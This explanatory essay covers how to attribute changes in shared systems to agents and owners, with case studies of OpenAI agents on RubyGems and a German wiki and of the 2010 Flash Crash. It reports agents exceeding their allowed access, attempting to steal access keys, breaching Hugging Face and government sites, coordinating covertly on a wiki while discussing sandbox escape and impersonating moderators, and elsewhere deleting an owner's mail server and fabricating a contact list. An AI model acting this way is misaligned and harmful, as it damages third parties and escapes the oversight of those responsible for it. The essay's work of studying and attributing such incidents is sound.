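# Accountability in multi-agent systems: assigning state changes to particular agents and owners

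## What it takes to assign a state change to an agent and an owner

Accountability in multi-agent systems means working out which software agent changed something in a shared database, market or website, whom that agent was working for, and what rules it was acting under. With one program and one user, a log usually contains the answers. They are harder to find when several agents work on the same data at the same time, because the outcome can depend on how their actions interleave, and because an agent may be working for someone the record doesn't name.

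Database engineers have studied versions of this problem for decades, and agents built on large language models (LLMs) are now bringing it into ordinary offices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents to one another in mid-2026. But agents working for different people in the same firm could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The Gradient Institute wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

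### Agents, states and rules

An agent is software that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the result. In an LLM agent, the model does the planning, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions. An agent does not need a language model, since self-driving cars and rule-based automation run the same kind of loop. Reid and colleagues point out that one design can run as many instances at once, each with its own context and behaviour. Saying "the stock agent did it" may therefore not identify which instance acted.

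A system's state is its recorded condition at a given moment, and a state transition is any change in that condition, such as an edit, a payment or a trade. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts state by who can change it. An agent's context window and reasoning are local, since no other agent can alter them directly. Files, game worlds and mailboxes that other agents can write to are shared. Only writes, not reads, change shared state.

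In one common mathematical model, all agents jointly produce every transition. *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021) defines the state that follows q as q′ = o(q, α₁, …, αₙ), where α₁ to αₙ are the actions of all n agents, including idle ones. A database can apply writes one at a time and link each to its writer, which seems to make investigation easier, but people usually complain about a state that several writes produced, such as an oversold warehouse or a program that no longer compiles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises that an attribution include the exact transition an action caused, since a "root cause" without one is only a summary.

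An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Its owner is the person or organisation on record as answerable for it. They are often the same, but a warehouse manager can own an agent that takes a particular order from a salesperson. Problems arise when an agent obeys someone who is neither. In an incident from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at a non-owner's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the deletion or the organisation that deployed the agent.

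"Policy" is easy to misread because it has two established meanings. To an auditor, a policy is a rule that permits or forbids an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. To a machine learning researcher, a policy is the function from states to actions that an agent uses to choose what to do, which game theorists call a strategy. In an LLM agent, the model, with its prompt and harness, serves as that function. An investigator wants a policy identifier for the exact version of the permission rules in force and, recorded separately, the version of the model that chose the action, because a sound model can work under obsolete rules and a poor one can make a foolish choice that the rules allow.

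### The oversold stock

A stock ledger shows 10 units. Agents A and B both sell from it, for different customers, and neither may sell more than the balance it has read. Both read a balance of 10. A then sells 7 units and enters the sale, and B does the same. The balance is now −4, and the firm has promised 14 units when it had only 10. The log lists the writer of each entry, but the oversale is not an entry, so the log lists no one for it.

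This conflict is a "structural race condition", which *S-Bus* (2026) defines as a history in which two agents read the same version of a piece of data, each prepare a change, and both commit against that version, with no fresh read after the first commit. B's figure of 10 was correct when B read it but out of date by the time B committed the sale. LLM agents are especially prone to this because they are slow. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the data several times while the model is reasoning.

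The form of the write matters too. Suppose each agent had overwritten the balance with its own arithmetic, 10 − 7 = 3. The ledger would then show a valid balance of 3 units, even though the agents had still promised 14. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a blind write in *CoAgent*, as opposed to a write that builds on the existing value.

They also measured a similar case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs many services across a pool of machines. A faulty update had left several services running a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair all of them, while Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one service, using whatever image that service was running. A listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds B read the bad image, at 6.1 seconds it built the canary from it, and at 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both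 agents reported success, but the canary was still running the bad image and had yet to receive live traffic.

If the two agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image. Likewise, in the ledger example, if A finishes before B starts, B reads 3 and its rule forbids the sale. Lyu and colleagues blame the interleaving, and think a stronger model would have acted no differently. On ten pairs of tasks that they chose or built to collide, uncoordinated agents reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. That figure doesn't measure how often such collisions happen in practice, but it suggests that uncoordinated agents rarely recover from one.

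### Which agent, and on whose behalf

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent whose action caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised that agent or answers for it. Either can succeed while the other fails. A firm may trace agent B to a particular salesperson and still be unable to explain what caused the oversale. Or it may know which agent misbehaved but be unable to identify the principal, because the agent worked through a service account shared by several teams, because it served many users and nobody logged which user each task was for, or because the identity system never linked it to anyone. Reid and colleagues say the technology to close these gaps already exists within a single organisation, but that closing them across organisational boundaries is harder.

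Causal attribution can require a record of what each agent read, which the ledger lacks. B kept to its rule if it read 10, but broke it if it read 3 and sold 7 anyway, and the log entry is the same in both cases. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant recorded steps contains, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. Reads are also hard to capture. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which reconstructs reads from web traffic, missed 74% of them on one software-engineering workload.

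### The but-for test

Suppose the record is complete, including reads. The standard way to answer the causal question is the but-for test from law, under which a defendant's action is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats this as the dominant test of factual cause in both tort and criminal law.

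Removing either agent's sale leaves a balance of 10 − 7 = 3 and no oversale, so both sales are but-for causes. B's entry arrived second and caused the balance to go from 3 to −4. If A's connection had been slower, B's entry would have arrived first and A's would have taken the balance below zero, with the same 14 units sold. The order of arrival is therefore very weak evidence of who brought about the oversale.

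Lawyers call this ordinary concurrent causation, in which two factors are each necessary for the harm and sufficient only together. Where both parties are wrongdoers, Anglo-American courts commonly hold each of them liable for the whole loss ("joint and several" liability). The but-for test does not determine whether A's or B's principal did anything wrong.

The test's result also depends on how the harm is described, which is easier to see in the Kubernetes case than in the ledger. If the harm is "the canary runs a bad image", only B is a cause, because the canary would not exist without B but would still run the bad image without A. If the harm is "the canary differs from the service it should mirror", which is how Lyu and colleagues describe the violation, A is also a cause, because without A's repair both would run the bad image and therefore match. An investigator therefore has to specify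 the harm before applying the test.

A counterfactual test also requires choosing what the agent would have done instead. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) frames an agent's contribution as the difference it would have made by acting otherwise, but A could have acted otherwise in many ways, such as selling nothing, selling 3, or reading the balance again. In a live system, it may be impossible to try out the alternative, because a failed attempt can change files and caches before the next one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats counterfactual reasoning as a check on an attribution rather than proof of it. If a third agent also sells 7, removing any one agent's action doesn't prevent the oversale, so the test finds no cause, and the case calls for degrees of responsibility.

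### Cause, blame, task and penalty

Nothing described so far establishes blame. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) separates how much a party contributed to an outcome from who bears responsibility for it. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) draws the most useful distinctions, using the example of two driverless cars that collide at a crossing.

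Under the weakest definition of responsibility, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided it. If two cars crash and either could have stopped, both are responsible for the crash. Likewise, if agents A and B oversell an item and each could have declined to sell, both are responsible for the oversale.

Blameworthiness requires knowledge as well as responsibility. A car that cannot judge the other's speed may be responsible without being blameworthy. But in Yazdanpanah and colleagues' formal analysis of the example, both cars are blameworthy, since stopping would have avoided the crash whatever the other car did. By that standard A and B are to blame too, because refusing to sell is always safe. This seems too strict for a ledger, because an agent that never sells is useless and A had no way of knowing that B was about to sell.

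Accountability adds a task: the agent had the job of bringing something about, was able to, and failed. A and B had the job of selling, and they sold. Unless somebody also gave them the job of keeping the balance above zero, neither is accountable for the oversale, and quite possibly nobody is. (Nian and colleagues use the same word more broadly, for an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility.)

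An agent is sanctionable only if it is blameworthy for breaking a norm that carries a penalty. A and B each kept their own norm, which concerned only the balance each had read. If the firm also had a norm about the outcome, "never oversell", A and B broke it together. Legal liability is a further step. In their work on teams, Yazdanpanah and colleagues allow that accountability can be one basis for liability, but the rest depends on the applicable law.

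Researchers disagree over whether software can bear any of this responsibility. Yazdanpanah and colleagues find it reasonable that an agent with some autonomy should take some of it, so that the owner is not the only candidate. Reid and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be sanctioned or made answerable. For a stock-selling agent the second view looks right, since someone else would have to pay any fine imposed on agent B. The distinctions still apply to people, and are arguably more useful there: who could have stopped the two agents from selling out of one balance, who knew that they were doing so, and whose job it was to check.

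### How causal attribution fails

One of the three mechanisms Reid and colleagues describe is a failure of traceability, in which the record has gaps or is scattered across several agents' contexts with no single complete log. The ledger's log is a mild case because it records writes but not reads.

They call another difficulty classification, where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. An episode in their report shows how this can happen, although they discuss it under a different heading. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing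 to find. The sequence of events is clear, but it is open to argument whether the decisive step was o3's invention or Sonnet's file. The answer depends partly on a distinction in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* between a component that merely passed on a bad state and one that had both the information and the responsibility to reject it.

The remaining mechanism is diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions interact to cause harm and no single step is decisive. Reid and colleagues regard the other two, gaps and classification, as problems that better record-keeping would solve. That is plainly true of gaps but less convincing for classification, where the record was already complete and a longer log could make the decisive step harder to find.

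They think diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents as a set. The ledger, once its log includes the reads, is about the smallest possible example, since it involves two reasonable sales that were both necessary and neither decisive. It is still practical to name both agents, but a list of two thousand, though accurate, would be of little use to the customer whose order never came. They suggest settling part of the matter beforehand by attaching accountability to roles, such as the owner of a system or of a control, so that it does not depend entirely on finding a culprit afterwards. In the warehouse, someone would answer for the balance itself, in addition to whoever answers for A and for B.

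## Tracing unidentified agents to OpenAI: the RubyGems and DseWiki incidents

An investigator in the warehouse can start from a list of the firm's own agents. RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share code packages for the Ruby language, had no such list in May 2026, when unfamiliar accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days. The packages carried no verifiable identity. In September, outside researchers concluded from public traces that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had run the agents responsible, and OpenAI confirmed it. A week earlier, researchers had tied OpenAI to similar activity on DseWiki, a 25-year-old, nearly dormant German wiki for programmers. In both incidents, the agents acted outside the restrictions OpenAI intended for them.

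### From May to October

The RubyGems dates below come from Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Most of the wiki dates come from a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. In July, OpenAI agents separately attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

| Date (2026) | Event |
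|---|---|
| 5 May | The earliest package later linked to the agents appears on RubyGems |
| 8 May | First package with "oai" in its name |
| 11–12 May | Agents submit over 2,000 packages and make test edits on another public wiki |
| 12 May | RubyGems suspends new registrations |
| 13 May | RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped and removes over 500 packages |
| 16 May | Registrations reopen |
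| 24 May | Agents begin posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 26–27 May | Agents publish five more packages |
| 2 June | A wiki moderator notices the posts and clears them |
| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 wiki edits, then stop; on 18 June they upload 83 more packages |
| 1–2 July | Last burst of wiki edits |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 4 September | Researchers publish the wiki report; OpenAI confirms the incident within three days |
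| 11 September | Kitts and colleagues publish the RubyGems report; OpenAI confirms by the next day |
| 2 October | Reuters reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations |

In May the flood of packages looked like an ordinary attack, though its aim was puzzling because many of the packages collected UK local government documents that anybody could already download. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors" using bot accounts. A 13 May bulletin from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) listed the attribution as unconfirmed and judged the technique deliberate and sophisticated.

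The package name oaidx6135652 was already public in a malware entry at Strobes (2026), dated 7 July, which did not identify an owner. Two months later, Kitts and colleagues included the name in the list they published as evidence against OpenAI.

### How outsiders came to look

The Hugging Face attack prompted the search. According to Willison, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of sites such agents might be able to write to, then checked the candidates and found the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours of their report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for similar names and phrases. Kitts and colleagues credit him with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded to RubyGems.

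That order of discovery can weaken resemblance as evidence, because a web search for text like the wiki posts will turn up similar text, whoever wrote it. Kitts and colleagues don't describe how Wiedermann-Möller found the packages, so it is unclear how far this applies to RubyGems. Still, it is a reason to give more weight to details that nobody was searching for than to a general likeness.

### Weighing the traces

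A trace counts in favour of an owner only if it is more probable when that owner ran the agents than when somebody else did. The quantity of interest is the ratio

P(trace | OpenAI ran the agents) / P(trace | somebody else ran them),

and a ratio near 1 means that the trace is no help. "Somebody else" could be an impostor who wanted OpenAI to take the blame. It could also be an innocent stranger, such as another customer of the same cloud provider, or a firm running its own agents on OpenAI's models. The stranger is easy to forget, and harder to rule out.

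Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, which classed them as entirely AI-generated. If the detector was right, a human programmer is less likely to have written them. As Kitts and colleagues acknowledge, this barely helps identify OpenAI as the source, because anyone with access to a capable model could have produced the same code.

Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one gave a Gmail address beginning "openaixyz". An impostor could easily have typed all of this. The three details also aren't independent evidence, since whoever names a package can fill in its author and address too.

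Still, the names don't look like an attempt to frame OpenAI. One of them, oaitest1778473828, ends in the standard computer timestamp for about 04:30 UTC on 11 May, the day the flood began, so it looks like a disposable label generated by a script. Someone trying to incriminate OpenAI would presumably have wanted the label noticed, but nobody published the connection for four months. It is harder to rule out an unrelated firm that had built agents on OpenAI's models, since it might well use "oai" as shorthand for its supplier. The label would then be accurate about the model but misleading about the owner.

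The agents signed their posts on the wiki with about 3,700 distinct names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. The objections to "oai" also apply to these names. The agents also discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators, so a name on the wiki was poor evidence of who was posting.

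Such names lost most of their remaining value as evidence on 4 September, when the reports came out and anyone who read them could copy the naming style. Before then, an impostor would have had to invent it. A newly discovered post signed "OpenAIResearcher" is useful evidence only if the host's own records date it to before the reports.

A website's server records the network address that each edit comes from, so addresses are harder to fake than names. But agents often run on rented cloud machines, and then the address identifies the cloud provider rather than the customer who ran the agent. Any other customer of the same provider, including an impostor, could have posted from similar addresses. The provider could presumably match an address and a time to a customer, but outside researchers could not.

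**Shared files and methods.** Infosecurity Magazine reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. It also reports that r.jina.ai, a web-retrieval service the wiki agents used heavily, appears in 1,397 packages, and that example.com, which the wiki agents used when testing whether they could post, appears in many. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a post on the second report, Willison (2026) finds the similar files and methods the most convincing part of the case.

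Anyone can use the retrieval service, and example.com is common in test code, so those two matches are weak evidence on their own. The 49 files are much stronger evidence, because two unrelated operators would be unlikely to want the same 49 files unless both were running the same set of test questions. That is a real possibility, since Willison describes the wiki agents as working on some sort of web research benchmark, and AI companies often use the same benchmarks.

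Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers as saying that the May agents were accessing different files of a similar character, mostly UK local government data. This is consistent with the 49 exact matches if those matches come from the later packages, most of which appeared on 18 June, when the wiki was near its busiest. In that case, the exact matches link the June uploads to the wiki, and the case for linking the May flood to it depends more on similar tasks, the retrieval service and the names.

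Either way, the shared files connect RubyGems to DseWiki, not directly to OpenAI. That connection could identify an owner only because OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own.

Nolan also reports that the wiki activity stopped abruptly after visits by people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. An impostor would have had to fake the visits and then stop the agents at the right moment, while an unrelated customer would have had no reason to stop them. This is the strongest public evidence of who owned the agents, but it relies on a single coincidence in timing. The agents might have finished their tasks, and some edits resumed on 1 July.

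Together, the traces made OpenAI by far the most probable owner. An impostor would have had to plan the deception in May and then leave it undiscovered until September. The traces were weaker evidence against an outsider running OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI's own statement settled that question. Tracing has been less successful in other cases. Axios reported in September that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, but for most of them could not trace it to any company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents "seemingly" built by OpenAI, which is about as much as the evidence supported. A verifiable identifier on each upload would have made most of this tracing unnecessary.

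### What OpenAI said, and to whom

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. In its statement, as Nolan summarises it, OpenAI classed the incident as misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases the company had already disclosed. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It did not say in the statement when it had learned of this one.

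In Reuters passages that Willison quotes, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and four said that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison points out that this denial doesn't address the rest of the account. If OpenAI staff did make the June visits to the wiki, someone at the company knew more than ten weeks before the public did, although an engineer who stops a misbehaving run may not tell senior management.

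OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement in the RubyGems incident faster. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement establishes that the agents were OpenAI's, but it covers much less than the researchers' report, which also alleges that the agents tried to steal other users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the attempt had worked. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems found no evidence that it had.

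RubyGems apparently went four months without being told who was behind the flood. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never informed them. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with RubyGems by 12 September. Willison sees two possible explanations for the silence, both bad in his view: either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and chose not to say. OpenAI later said it was working back through its records month by month. This fits the first explanation, since it would reach May after July and June, but does not rule out the second.

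The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it received it. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

### Conflicting accounts

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx wrote the September report, almost entirely from public packages. TechRadar wrongly credits it to RubyGems. The error matters for attribution because it implies that the victim identified the attacker, perhaps from its own server logs. Infosecurity Magazine comes closer, crediting the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit. For the earlier wiki report, noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* lists Von Arx as from Nightingale, Kitts and Cormac Slade Byrd as its contractors, and Thomas Larsen as a co-signatory.

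The reported dates vary. The wiki edits began in May 2026, but two machine-written entries in the OECD's incident monitor put them in the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) gives spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023. Accounts also differ on how long the edits lasted, with some saying six weeks and others two months. The DseWiki posts span just under six weeks, but the total is seven and a half weeks if the earlier test edits on the other wiki are included. Likewise, the RubyGems incident began on 5 May counting from the earliest package, or on 11 May counting from the flood.

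Most of the differing totals seem to measure different things. For RubyGems, 500 is the number of packages removed by 13 May, and 2,000 is the number the agents submitted. For the wiki, published totals range from "more than 15,000" edits to the roughly 18,000 posts in ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and the sources don't explain the gap. Ellison's figure of over 1,200 agents for the wiki is probably a mix-up, since investigators reported that number for Hugging Face.

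### The owner's logs

The Hugging Face case suggests that attribution can be hard even for the owner, which has the logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, about a day after an internal alert gave it a reason to look.

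The company then began a much wider search. At the end of July it had disclosed access to accounts on four more services during the same incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations, Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports. OpenAI had said the work would take months. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

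According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, the search covers unauthorised access or changes to websites, password actions, and the use of sensitive credentials. OpenAI uses AI to sift the records because it estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read them. If the AI misses an incident, a human may never see it.

In Australia, the delays lasted months. An OpenAI agent got into a portal run by Services Australia on 18 June, and the public learned of it three months later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI found another case, in which an agent had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying the Guardian,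 says that OpenAI told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. So the company took more than three months to find the incident and two days to check it.

The figure of 100 counts the organisations OpenAI notified, not break-ins. In the blog post that The News International quotes, OpenAI says it errs on the side of notifying when its models' activity exposes a potential weakness, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. OpenAI expected to find and notify more organisations.

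Outsiders can check little of this. According to statements quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI published anonymised summaries and let each organisation decide whether to go public. A victim may need time to fix a weakness before strangers hear of it, but the same piece cites Mackenzie Arnold's objection that other incident-reporting regimes essentially never defer to the target's wishes, and allow 90 days at most. Anonymity also prevents researchers from comparing incidents as they did for RubyGems, where files from one known incident helped to explain another.

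### An owner, but no particular agent

In Reid and colleagues' terms, the researchers achieved partial principal attribution and very little causal attribution. They identified OpenAI as the organisation accountable for the agents, but not which person or team there had authorised the runs, and the company's public statements don't identify one.

The 3,700 names on the wiki do not match agents one to one, because one instance could sign several names and several instances could share one. The same is true of the accounts on RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues had access only to the packages, not to the agents' reasoning, so they could not say why the agents had chosen this course or which instance had chosen it first.

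Investigators with inside access can learn details that are not available on public web pages. Redwood Research, a non-profit that had a researcher on the Hugging Face review, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack. But Nolan reports that OpenAI set the review's terms, confined it to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the investigators only a few days on site.

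How much the missing detail matters depends on the harm. RubyGems closed registrations for four days because of the flood as a whole, and removing any one package, or probably any one agent, would not have changed that. For that harm, the owner's name may be most of what RubyGems needs. But a particular instance wrote the code that attempted to steal keys, perhaps after reading another instance's code, and OpenAI's confirmation does not distinguish it from the others, most of which may have done nothing worse than fetch council documents.

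The rules the agents were under are just as unclear. In the statement that Reuters quotes, OpenAI conceded that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Neither the packages nor the wiki pages carried a policy identifier or a model version, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent broke its rules or had been given poor ones. If OpenAI recorded these details, they are somewhere in the 50 petabytes of data.

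## The 2010 Flash Crash and identifiers for traders and algorithms

Nobody outside OpenAI could look up whose software was acting on RubyGems, but regulators could do so in the US market for stock-index futures, because the exchange gave them account numbers for the buyer and seller in every trade. Regulators and others still arrived at several explanations for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes that afternoon and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

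### How one order changes the next

Most accounts of the crash begin with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on an electronic platform run by CME Group, the Chicago exchange company. The platform keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that have not yet traded. The book is shared state, since any trader can change what the others see by adding or cancelling an order. *The Flash Crash*, another paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the book's rules. Orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. CME publishes the quantities waiting at ten price levels on each side, but not the traders' names.

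Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at a price of 1,100.00, for 150 at 1,099.75 and for 400 at 1,099.50. A trader sells 200 contracts at the best available prices. The sale uses up the 100 at the top and 100 of the next 150, so the best price a seller can now get is 1,099.75, and only for 50 contracts. Every program that monitors the order book receives this change as input. One may sell because it has a rule to do so whenever the price drops a step. Another, which buys and resells within seconds, may lower its bid because it already holds as many contracts as its limits allow. Each response changes the book again.

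An order can have this effect even if it never trades. If somebody offers 2,000 contracts at 1,101.00 and nobody buys them, a program that compares total supply with total demand will still register excess supply and may start selling.

This problem differs from the oversold warehouse because CME's matching engine handles orders one at a time and never sells the same contract twice. But a trader who reads the order book correctly and follows every rule can still set off a chain of responses that nobody wanted.

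### One large sale

The main official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US regulators for futures and shares. In passages that Kirilenko and colleagues quote, the staff say the market was already volatile and running short of buyers. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The seller was Waddell & Reed, and it was apparently not hard to identify. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and that the regulators highlighted one that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51.

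The company used an automated program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800, and if alarm then doubled the volume, it would aim to sell 3,600. Volume includes contracts that fast traders pass back and forth among themselves, so the program could sell faster just when few buyers intended to keep their contracts.

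By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

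On this account, one sale triggered the crash in a market already vulnerable to one, so the sale was a but-for cause but not the only cause. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the report, says "there was no one culprit".

CME Group (2010) objected on 1 October, the day after the date on the report. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. It also said that more than half of the seller's contracts had traded while the market was rising, which agrees with the staff's figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 were still unsold at 2:45. CME called the sale a legitimate hedge, entered in small quantities and in line with normal practice. As operator of the market, CME had an obvious interest in the matter. CME Group (2015)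 later maintained that it and the regulators had both concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, which is hard to reconcile with a staff report whose account starts with a sale of futures.

A small share of volume is weak evidence of a small effect, because volume counts a contract each time it changes hands. Comparing the sale with the number of contracts that professional intermediaries were prepared to hold is more informative. Kirilenko and colleagues put the intermediaries' combined net holdings at no more than 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied, and the program had sold nearly six times that many by 2:45.

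Even so, the size of the sale doesn't seem enough to explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, predict the price impact of a large order from its dollar size and the market's normal volume and volatility. Their formula predicts a fall of 0.61% for the Waddell & Reed sale, but the actual fall was 5.12%. (The conventional rule, that selling 1% of a market lowers its price by 1%, predicts 0.03%.) Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have magnified its effect. If their formula is right, size alone explains about an eighth of the fall, and the rest has to come from the speed, the fragile state of the market and other traders' responses.

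### Sixteen fast accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues studied those responses. They had records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May, with identifiers for the accounts on both sides of each trade, covering more than 15,000 accounts. No field marked an account as a high-frequency trader, so they classified accounts by behaviour. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day but kept its net position small, and they classed the 16 most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders. They used only trades from the three days before the crash to assign these categories, so that an account's conduct during the crash could not affect its label.

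The fast traders accounted for 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. They bought as prices began to fall but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the five-second pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 of these as prices dropped much further. The slower intermediaries kept what they had bought until after the pause. The second-by-second relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the earlier days.

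So the fast traders probably did on 6 May what they did every day. They could still have contributed to the crash, because trading that is harmless when thousands of buy orders are waiting can do damage when almost none are.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their causal language over the years. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded. In a May 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the published paper, they report only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change, and in the text they draw no causal inference from the comparison because prices and holdings determine each other. The account-level records, which they had throughout,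 were consistent with all three formulations.

### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis partly from his home in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel.

His main tool was a program that placed a block of large sell orders, typically five, at successive price levels a few steps above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the whole block, usually in under half a second, so the orders stayed visible but hardly ever traded. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) gives the figures for 6 May. Sarao ran the program for over 4 hours and 25 minutes in total, and it modified its orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81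 contracts traded. Before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, the orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book and were worth about $170 million to over $200 million.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen any of this apart from the 81 contracts, because their data omitted orders that never traded.

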